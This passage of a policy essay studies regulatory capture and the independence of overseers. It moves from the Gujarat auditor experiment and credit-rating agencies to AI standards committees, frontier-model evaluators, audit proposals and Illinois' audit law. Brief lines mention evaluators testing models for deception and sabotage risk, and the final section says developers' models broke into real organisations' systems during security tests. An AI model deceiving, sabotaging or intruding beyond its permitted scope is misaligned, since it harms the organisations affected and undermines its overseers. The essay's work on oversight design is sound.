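Credit-rating agencies also depend on the companies they judge, because a bond's issuer usually pays for its rating. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose after a third agency entered a market that two had dominated. The third agency seems to have made the first two more lenient, as the theory of forum shopping predicts. The higher ratings also gave investors less accurate information, which would be surprising under the main alternative explanation, that borrowers had become safer and deserved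 better ratings.

Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that make closer comparisons. In one, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake with the company. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences in the companies' credit risk cannot explain the gap, although differences in the agencies' methods might explain some of it.

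Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Commercial pressure can therefore affect one part of an overseer more than another. A count of overseers would miss this difference, even though investors would have done better to rely on the surveillance team.

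Some American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two judge the same bank, and found that federal examiners were stricter. The difference cannot be due to weak banks seeking out lenient examiners, because the schedule determines which examiner comes next.

The difference does not prove that banks had captured the state examiners. These examiners may know local banks better and have good reason to worry less, or they may care more about keeping credit available to local businesses. Strictness is also a poor measure of accuracy. Researchers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading against a second measurement of the same chimney, but there is no equivalent measurement of a bank to show which examiner was right.

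Alternating between examiners protects more than letting a bank choose its own, since the bank eventually has to face the stricter one. It protects less than requiring both examiners to approve, because a dangerous practice can continue until the stricter examiner's turn. That delay could be serious for AI because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whereas a bank can often correct a bad loan policy a year later.

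### Applying the results to AI auditing

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that auditors become lenient when the firm they judge can hire, pay and dismiss them. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has the same reason to please its client, and the Gujarat results suggest that certification and compulsory rotation are not enough to remove that incentive. The best-tested alternative is to assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool.

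Random assignment would protect less well in a field with only a few developers and evaluators. In the second year, 27 audit firms worked under Gujarat's new rules. If each firm had been equally likely to get any plant, its chance of being assigned to a given plant at least once in five years would have been 17 percent. With five evaluators, the equivalent chance for an evaluator and a given developer would be 67 percent. A developer could therefore expect to deal with a friendly evaluator again, and the evaluator could expect the developer to remember a favour.

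Small numbers would also make an accuracy bonus harder to run. Suppose that five frontier developers each release four important models a year and one evaluator examines each model. Rechecking 20 percent of these examinations would produce four comparisons a year, far too few to rank the evaluators fairly. The Gujarat researchers had more than 13,000 audit readings. But a government could afford to recheck all 20 examinations, whereas Gujarat's regulator could not recheck every reading at every plant.

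Rechecks of AI models would be harder to interpret than rechecks of chimneys. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator test it. But the colleges measured the same pollutant by the same method and compared it with a legal limit, whereas AI evaluators may disagree about which questions to ask, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, and how much of that ability is too much. If the second evaluator finds a danger that the first missed, the first may have been honest but less skilled or less lucky.

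A bonus for matching the recheck could do harm if nobody knows the true answer, because evaluators can earn it by copying the rechecker's methods. They would then share the rechecker's blind spots, and both could miss the same problems. Gujarat's auditors could earn the bonus only by measuring pollution properly, because the colleges' readings were close to the truth.

AI evaluators may also need longer to understand a developer's systems than an auditor needs to sample waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would help AI evaluators but also give them more time to become close to the developer. Duflo and colleagues add that a few large auditors might behave better than many small ones because they have more reputation to lose, although American experience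 suggests that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Someone would also have to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities at least once at about 10 percent of the plants, and pollution fell mainly at the plants whose owners had the most reason to fear a cutoff. An accurate report that a model is dangerous might change little if no government can delay the model's release.

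Schikora's experiment suggests a simple precaution for joint approval. Each AI overseer could record a final verdict before learning what the others think. This would prevent a lenient overseer from talking a reluctant one out of using its veto. It would not make the overseers independent, because the officials' first choices in his experiment were no more honest than those of a single official.

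In all these studies, firms or clients wanted leniency for themselves, and no party tried to control a whole field of overseers. A reform like Gujarat's would be vulnerable to a party that did, though this did not matter in the experiment. Whoever ran the central pool and the random draw could have chosen the auditors of all 233 plants, a power that no single plant had under the old rules.

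## Interviews, membership counts and lobbying records on AI rules

Researchers and campaigners have studied how AI rules are made by interviewing experts, counting the members of standards committees and collecting public records of lobbying. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the people who write the rules. The existing methods can show who takes part and how, but they are much weaker at showing whether a rule would have been different without the companies' involvement, which anyone alleging capture has to establish.

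### Seventeen expert interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics or other researchers; and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

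The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy, asked them to add any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academia | 10 | Funding research or supplying the compute for it |
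| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical skill or fame |
| Media | 7 | Influencing policymakers through the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates, or offering favours such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |
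| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |

Companies can set the agenda without using money or threats. They tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, or they publish their own safety policies before any law exists, which gives legislators a template. One interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details because officials know less about them. Civil society groups without engineers struggle to join these arguments. The ten mentions of academia relate to the concentration of compute, because university researchers who need a company's machines have a reason not to offend it.

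Most of the experts who feared capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and most did not believe American policy was already captured.

The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. Wei and colleagues found some of their experts through referrals and people they knew, so several may have heard the same stories from the same contacts. The prepared table made answers easier to compare but may also have prompted some of them. Experts can also only report what they have seen or heard about, so they are more likely to know about a dinner with a senator than a private promise of a job, which may have no witnesses.

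Some of the examples are on the public record. Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, who was then Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The record does not show that one led to the other.

The strict definition of capture is also hard to apply, because anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, and the experts interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether it harmed the public interest.

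### Lobbyists, meetings and public comments

Unlike interviews, lobbying records do not rely on people's memories. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those working in Washington in 2023. That same year, 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

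These figures show unequal access, but they are crude measures of effort. A lobbyist who mentions AI once a year counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The totals also combine companies that may want opposite things, such as a developer of open-weight models and a competitor that wants them restricted. Trade associations can hide such disagreements. Some interviewees thought large companies have more say over what an association asks for, which officials may then mistake for the view of the whole industry.

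Public comments on proposed rules at least record what each party asked for. Tran and colleagues found that companies cite less evidence than most other organisations, but their study also suggests that companies leave some of the citing to their associations. In comments of equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did. Counting only the companies' own comments therefore understates how much evidence industry supplies.

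Tran and colleagues also describe research on how agencies respond to public comments. Love examined 854 federal rules on all subjects issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will survive a court challenge. Yackee and colleagues nevertheless found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Both findings can be true, since an agency may reject most of what companies ask for and still give them more than it gives anyone else.

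Press coverage is a third source of evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news articles published around large international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The result is a useful catalogue of tactics but a poor guide to how common or successful they are, because reporters write more about open disputes than quiet agreements. Also, anyone who searches for known patterns of capture will probably find some in any industry that lobbies.

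### How the standards committees admit members and vote

Technical committees write much of the detail of European AI law. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as some used in schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure, to manage risks and use suitable data, but it does not define what counts as enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that define this. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

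A company joins through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It pays a membership fee and asks to take part in that country's delegation, and a company with offices in several countries can do this in each one. Every national body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on a position by consensus, and the national delegations vote on strategy and draft standards. Working groups write the drafts, also by consensus, and their members speak for themselves and their employers.

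Four organisations represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups on JTC 21. They take part in discussions but have no vote. The EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, according to figures in the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Any other interested party can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

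In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, the voting members are also national standards bodies. The four European organisations have no automatic right to attend its meetings.

The European Commission assesses each standard that JTC 21 finishes, and companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. National governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. This is a form of joint approval, but a group trying to capture the process that only wants to delay a standard can do so inside the committee.

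The second check would be weaker if both bodies relied on the same people. The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, and EY also has representatives on JTC 21. The Commission has decided to use its own staff to assess the AI standards.

### Disputed counts of JTC 21's members

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were on the committee or whom others described as members. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

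The group saw no reason to think its method was biased, but many members are missing from its list. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If there were 200 members, including all 143 people on the list, corporations and consultancies could have had between 39 and 68 percent of the seats, depending on how many of the 57 missing members worked for them. With 300 members, the range would be 26 to 78 percent.

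The Commission's statements leave unclear whether industry has a majority. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still made up most of the participants, though it had no official breakdown. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the task group, had no obvious motive to understate industry's share.

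Both counts could be roughly right if they classified consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with industry because they may work for corporate clients, whom they do not have to disclose. If the questionnaire let them call themselves independent, they would have counted as non-industry. Not counting consultants, corporations employed only 38 percent of the people on the campaign group's list.

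The Commission also argues that a large industry presence is reasonable because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineers who know how the systems work, and because companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The largest companies do not hold all the important posts. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group writing the standards on risk management and quality management, two of the most important for the AI Act.

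### One company in several delegations

A count of members also misses how a company can multiply its influence. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies coordinate their employees in different national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, and said they all had the same line manager. Their agreement had a common cause, since they worked for the same employer despite belonging to separate delegations.

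Some national committees publish their membership, which gives firmer evidence than LinkedIn. Industry has 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France and Britain. Only two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. But few members are active. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that pays one expert to write full-time may therefore have more influence than ten companies that only attend.

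Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require them to present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they can still influence what the committee agrees on and how strongly the delegation argues for it.

The European committee, JTC 21, also depends on the international one, SC 42. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by mid-2025, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC. A Huawei executive chairs SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia lead some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven international standards from JTC 21's published progress list, and six of those standards had an editor from a company. A company that writes the first draft at SC 42 may therefore influence the European standard without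 winning a vote in Europe.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited it at the international committee, SC 42, and also edited the corresponding work at the European committee, JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's standard for quality management. The push failed. The standard would have let companies weigh risks to people's rights against business opportunities, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and rights.

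Other experts on JTC 21 objected, and the committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where the law required. The Commission separately ruled that the international standard was unsuitable. Industry did not get the standard it wanted, even though it had the editor, the first draft and many of the seats.

The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, and one expert in the study by Wei and colleagues thought that some companies might be obstructing standards bodies on purpose. None of them offered direct evidence of intent, and a sincere dispute over a bad draft would look much the same from outside as deliberate stalling.

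### Access to the EU code of practice

Makers of general-purpose models can use a separate, voluntary code of practice to show compliance with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025, while the code was being drafted, that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part. The chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Model providers could discuss the code's content with the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend.

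The campaign group expected the providers to do most of the work in these workshops. It returned to the subject in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which accuses large technology companies of weakening the rules. There is an innocent explanation for separate meetings. Only the providers know what some measures would involve, and they may be unwilling to discuss their security in front of competitors and critics. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who chaired working groups, argued that the code would make mostly foreign companies follow some basic rules and reduce risks they are best placed to reduce.

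The providers clearly had better access than anyone else. To show that this access weakened the code, someone would have to compare successive drafts with what the providers asked for in the workshops, and check whether the chairs had independent reasons for each change. A public record of the workshops would make this possible without opening them to everyone.

The providers can also influence the code without attending meetings. Because the code is voluntary, they can refuse to sign a strict version, and the chairs may weaken it to win their signatures. Opening the workshops to everyone would not remove that power.

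### Whether companies want rules that keep rivals out

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers to newcomers in recent decades. His example is Amazon, which grew by finding ways around existing competition law. He therefore questions the usual account of capture, in which leading companies seek rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

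Amazon's case alone cannot establish a pattern across the industry, and the company's skill at avoiding one kind of law is weak evidence of what it would do if it could help write another. Still, the interviews by Wei and colleagues give Ball some support. One expert said AI developers were not seeking barriers to entry because they had yet to succeed commercially. Another thought such barriers irrelevant when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

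The first of these reasons has weakened since early 2024, now that Anthropic alone has earned tens of billions of dollars in a year. The second applies mainly to competitors at the frontier, so a licence could still keep out smaller companies that adapt open-weight models, which cost far less to build on. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may also want laws, as well as technical standards, to match their existing practices.

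Dickinson expects large companies to succeed at this because a badly designed rule benefits a few companies while its costs are spread thinly over the public. If a rule gained one company $100 million and cost 100 million people $2 each, the public would lose twice what the company gained, but each person would have little reason to fight over $2.

Even if Ball is right about barriers, companies could capture a regulator to weaken its rules, which most of the interviewed experts feared. His second, stronger argument is that AI threatens the income of well-organised groups such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and that a central AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI work that competes with theirs.

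These groups would compete with the AI companies for the regulator's attention, which could make the regulator harder for either side to control. But Ball worries that a regulator could give each group the restriction it wants. That could happen without any one party capturing the regulator, and adding more regulators would not prevent it if each had the power to restrict AI.

### State laws or one federal rule

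The number of legislatures matters for the same reasons as the number of regulators. American states have passed their own AI laws, and Congress could replace them with a single federal rule (pre-emption). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules a company faces without one. Colorado requires developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, California has passed about 17 narrower laws, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Governors in about 13 states have issued orders on the government's own use of AI, and the orders define AI differently.

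Faveri and colleagues argue that overlapping rules leave companies unsure which ones apply to them and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Google's charitable arm paid for the report and two Microsoft employees were among its advisers, and both companies want simpler rules. But the point about new companies is sound. Suppose 20 states each have a law that costs a company $1 million to comply with. The total of $20 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Unless states exempt small companies, many separate laws can therefore increase concentration among developers even while they make lawmakers harder to capture.

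How much harder it is to capture rules set by many states depends on whether a company can treat the states differently. If it sells one product nationwide, it has to satisfy the strictest state, as under joint approval, and winning over 19 of 20 legislatures achieves little. If it can switch off a feature in one state, or leave a small market, it can ignore a strict law there. A company that wants to hinder a competitor has an easier task, because a suitable law in one large state may be enough.

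Federal pre-emption would replace the contests over state laws with a single one in Congress. A company that won there would no longer need to lobby the states, while the losers could not turn to a friendlier state. The result would depend heavily on what replaced the state laws. As of October 2025, Faveri and colleagues knew of no federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. If Congress removed the state laws without passing a federal one, a company that wants no rules would therefore get everything it could have gained by capturing every state.

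A single federal policy can also change very quickly. In January 2025, the new Trump administration revoked the previous president's order on AI and asked agencies to undo what they had done under it. A president cannot revoke Colorado's law by executive order, so state laws give some protection against sudden changes in federal policy. But Congress can override all the states at once, so a captor strong enough to win there does not have to win in any state, however many of them regulate AI.

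### Telling influence from capture

Suppose a standards committee accepts 60 percent of the amendments that companies propose and 30 percent of those from civil society groups. The companies may have captured the committee, or they may have proposed smaller changes, written them better, or known more about the technology. The acceptance rates alone are consistent with all of these explanations.

A better test would be to have engineers with no ties to the industry rate how each amendment would affect protection for the public, without knowing who proposed it. If the committee accepted 60 percent of the companies' amendments that were rated harmful, but only 10 percent of equally harmful ones from other members, expertise could not explain the difference. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would also require the same pattern over many decisions and evidence of intent, such as internal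 messages or instructions to consultants.

It would help to look for cases where a company's interests conflict with expert advice, as they did over ISO/IEC 42001. When the two agree, a captured committee and an honest one will reach the same decision.

JTC 21's records could support much of this research, since they include drafts, comments and minutes. But its members are not allowed to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for, and CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it must refuse public access to such documents because disclosure would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. It also said that the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Even an investigator with full access to the platform would therefore have to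 identify the members' employers some other way.

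## Case reports on AI auditors and evaluators

Outsiders can find out more about the organisations that test frontier models than about the members of JTC 21, but large gaps remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Most testers work under confidential contracts. The public evidence comes mainly from single cases, such as one evaluator, law or accident. A case can prove that a particular failure happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar cases stayed private.

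### Who tests frontier models

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI outside the developers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, has 15 to 20. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well models can hack, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

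| Evaluator | Who picks it | Who pays | Access | Who publishes | Developers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers agree to its tests | British government | Models before release, sometimes internal documents | AISI, in part | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
| CAISI | Developers agree to its tests | US government | Models before release | CAISI, rarely in detail | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
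| METR | Developer | Mainly donors | Some models before release, some internal documents | METR, within agreed terms | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Developer | Donors and developers | Some models before release | Apollo or the developer, within agreed terms | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Irregular | Developer | Developers and investors | Runs the tests, often on its own systems | Mostly the developer | At least Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |

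Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. The few that get a model before its release rarely have it for more than a few weeks, and they almost never see its training data or inner workings. Developers also often decline to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, so a later model might pass a test because it was trained on those questions.

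AISI, CAISI and METR are fairly independent of developers for funding, Apollo is less so, and Irregular is the least independent, but all five depend on developers for access to models. AISI would keep its budget and METR would keep its donors even if every developer were angry with them, but both would lose much of their work if developers stopped sharing unreleased models. The two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, also depend on politicians, who may want good relations with a company for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

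An evaluator's funding can also change. Brundage and colleagues called Apollo a non-profit in January 2026. A later CNBC report, relayed by Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, described it as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company that can have shareholders.

In tests, AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence of the institutes' skill but weak evidence of their independence, since developers usually want to fix faults before customers find them. A harder test of independence is whether an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and still get access to the next model. METR has at least read the unredacted version of a safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which few evaluators have been able to do.

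OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knows that the other may test its models next, which gives both a reason to soften their criticism.

### Audits of whole companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as well as their models. An auditor would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards. Those practices would include how the company uses models internally, protects them from theft and decides whether to release them. The auditor would interview staff and read confidential records.

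The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper recommends the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

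Nobody can yet provide the two highest levels. An employee could switch off a safeguard or carry a model out of the building on a memory stick, and this might leave no trace in the records the auditor sees. Whistleblower rewards and a complete account of how the company used its compute would make these acts harder to hide.

Several of the people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could sell or carry out these audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. They are also among the people who know best how little access evaluators get, and they write candidly about their field's weaknesses.

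One weakness is opinion shopping, in which a developer looks for the auditor most likely to give it a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards invite this, while overly rigid ones reduce audits to box-ticking. They recommend standard contracts, so that an auditor can't win business by accepting less access. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people who move between a developer and an auditor to wait before working on that developer's audits. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, a rule that would exclude many experts who hold shares in AI companies.

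They also want a large pool of auditors, partly so that the failure of one would not disable the whole system. A large pool would help if a government assigned the auditors. But if developers chose them, new auditors could make existing ones more lenient, as the entry of the third credit-rating agency seems to have done to its competitors.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor would struggle to stay within that limit. Under a 10 percent limit, an auditor with five of them as clients would have to earn at least half of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, which would make auditors easier to hire but would also make it easier for clients to influence them.

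They do not recommend a particular way to pay auditors, but they want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the developer. The options include an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. A fund could copy the central pool in Gujarat.

Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns. One with $5 billion in assets would bear at most 5 percent of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, so it would have little reason to pay for a close look at the worst risks.

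### The American accounting board as a model

The paper's main answer to opinion shopping is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the firms that audit publicly traded companies. It was responding to the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor had approved accounts that concealed its debts.

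The board writes auditing standards, registers audit firms, inspects their work and investigates failures. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its rules. The reform added this oversight but still let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The AI version would be a non-profit that could pay more than a government agency does. A government would approve its standards. The non-profit would accredit auditors, sometimes check an audit by having another auditor repeat it, and withdraw accreditation after serious violations.

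Suppose ten auditors are available and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being lax. A developer that picks its own auditor needs only one of the ten to be lax, while a developer whose auditor is drawn at random by a regulator gets a lax one only by chance. The table shows the chance that a lax auditor examines the developer in each case, with and without a board that finds and removes 90 percent of lax auditors.

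| Who picks the auditor | No board | With a board |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 89% | 18% |
| A random draw | 20% | About 2% |

In this example, a very effective board makes free choice about as safe as a random draw with no board. Combining the board with a random draw is far safer than using either alone. But the board could itself become a common cause of failure. If there were a 5 percent chance that the captor controlled the board and kept every lax auditor in business, the 18 percent would rise to 22 percent, and the 2 percent to about 3 percent.

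Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this. The board would have varied sources of funding and many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove members. This last protection would prevent a single government from threatening the board if governments had to agree to remove a member, but if each could remove members alone, any of them could threaten it.

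The accounting reform is also an imperfect precedent. According to the paper, conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing since Sarbanes-Oxley, and audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. An accountant can at least compare a company's books with its bank statements, but an AI auditor has no equally reliable evidence of what a model can do.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

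Illinois has passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026, and it became the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

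The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own plan.

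The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise, disclose conflicts of interest and see all the material it reasonably needs. The lead auditor must sign the report.

These rules forbid the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company being audited. Certification and compulsory rotation did not solve that problem in Gujarat, and the Illinois text contains neither.

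The developer also controls much of what others see. It may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It then redacts the report, for example to protect trade secrets, publishes it, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing would have to get the full report some other way.

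The auditor can't stop a release. If a developer's releases were spread evenly over the year, a model would be on the market for six months on average before the next audit. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, takes in $3 million in about 23 minutes, so the penalty would matter more as a public finding of misconduct than as a cost.

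OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. But TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards or certification. This objection also supports the case for an accounting-style board, which would supply both the standards and the certification.

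Two leading developers support the law. They probably don't expect it to burden smaller competitors, since its revenue threshold exempts most of them. Their support could mean that they prefer a mild state law to a stricter one, or that they believe audits are good for safety.

The law may also matter outside Illinois. California and New York have similar laws without an annual audit, and legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer has to obey the laws of all three states, which resembles joint approval. But the audit requires only one auditor, whom the developer chooses, and a second state that accepted the same report would add no further check.

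### Who chooses the overseer in other arrangements

Two Californian bills from 2025 would also have left the choice of auditor to companies. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar scheme. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would have made bad auditors easier to find, but the agency would not have assigned auditors to companies.

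In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must undergo independent outside evaluation unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator. That exception is reasonable in such a small field, but it gives developers a reason not to search very hard. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on "notified bodies", which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes as independent organisations that EU countries designate to check compliance. A company that needs a notified body can generally choose among those designated.

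On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Of these three checks, only the auditor is outside the company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can ignore them or hire a different auditor.

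Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see far more than an evaluator who gets a finished model for two weeks. They would also spend every day among the developer's staff, which is how cultural capture usually begins. Rotating them between developers would reduce that risk, but each developer would then worry about its secrets leaking to competitors.

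| Arrangement | Legal status | Who chooses the outside overseer | Can the overseer stop a release? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | No | Free choice |
| California SB 813, original form | Bill introduced in 2025 | Developer, from licensed bodies | No | Free choice, and optional |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Company that needs an audit | No | Free choice from a register |
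| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Developer | No | Free choice |
| White House accord | Voluntary accord | Company | Only if the company accepts it | Free choice |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies' own pledges | Developer | Only if the developer accepts it | Free choice |

None of these arrangements requires joint approval, so more auditors would give developers more choice without giving the public another veto. A legislature could change that by requiring both an auditor and a government institute to approve a release, or it could keep a single auditor and take the choice away from the developer.

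### Four developers with the same contractor

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. At first these looked like separate failures at competing companies. Irregular later confirmed that they were all the same problem, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

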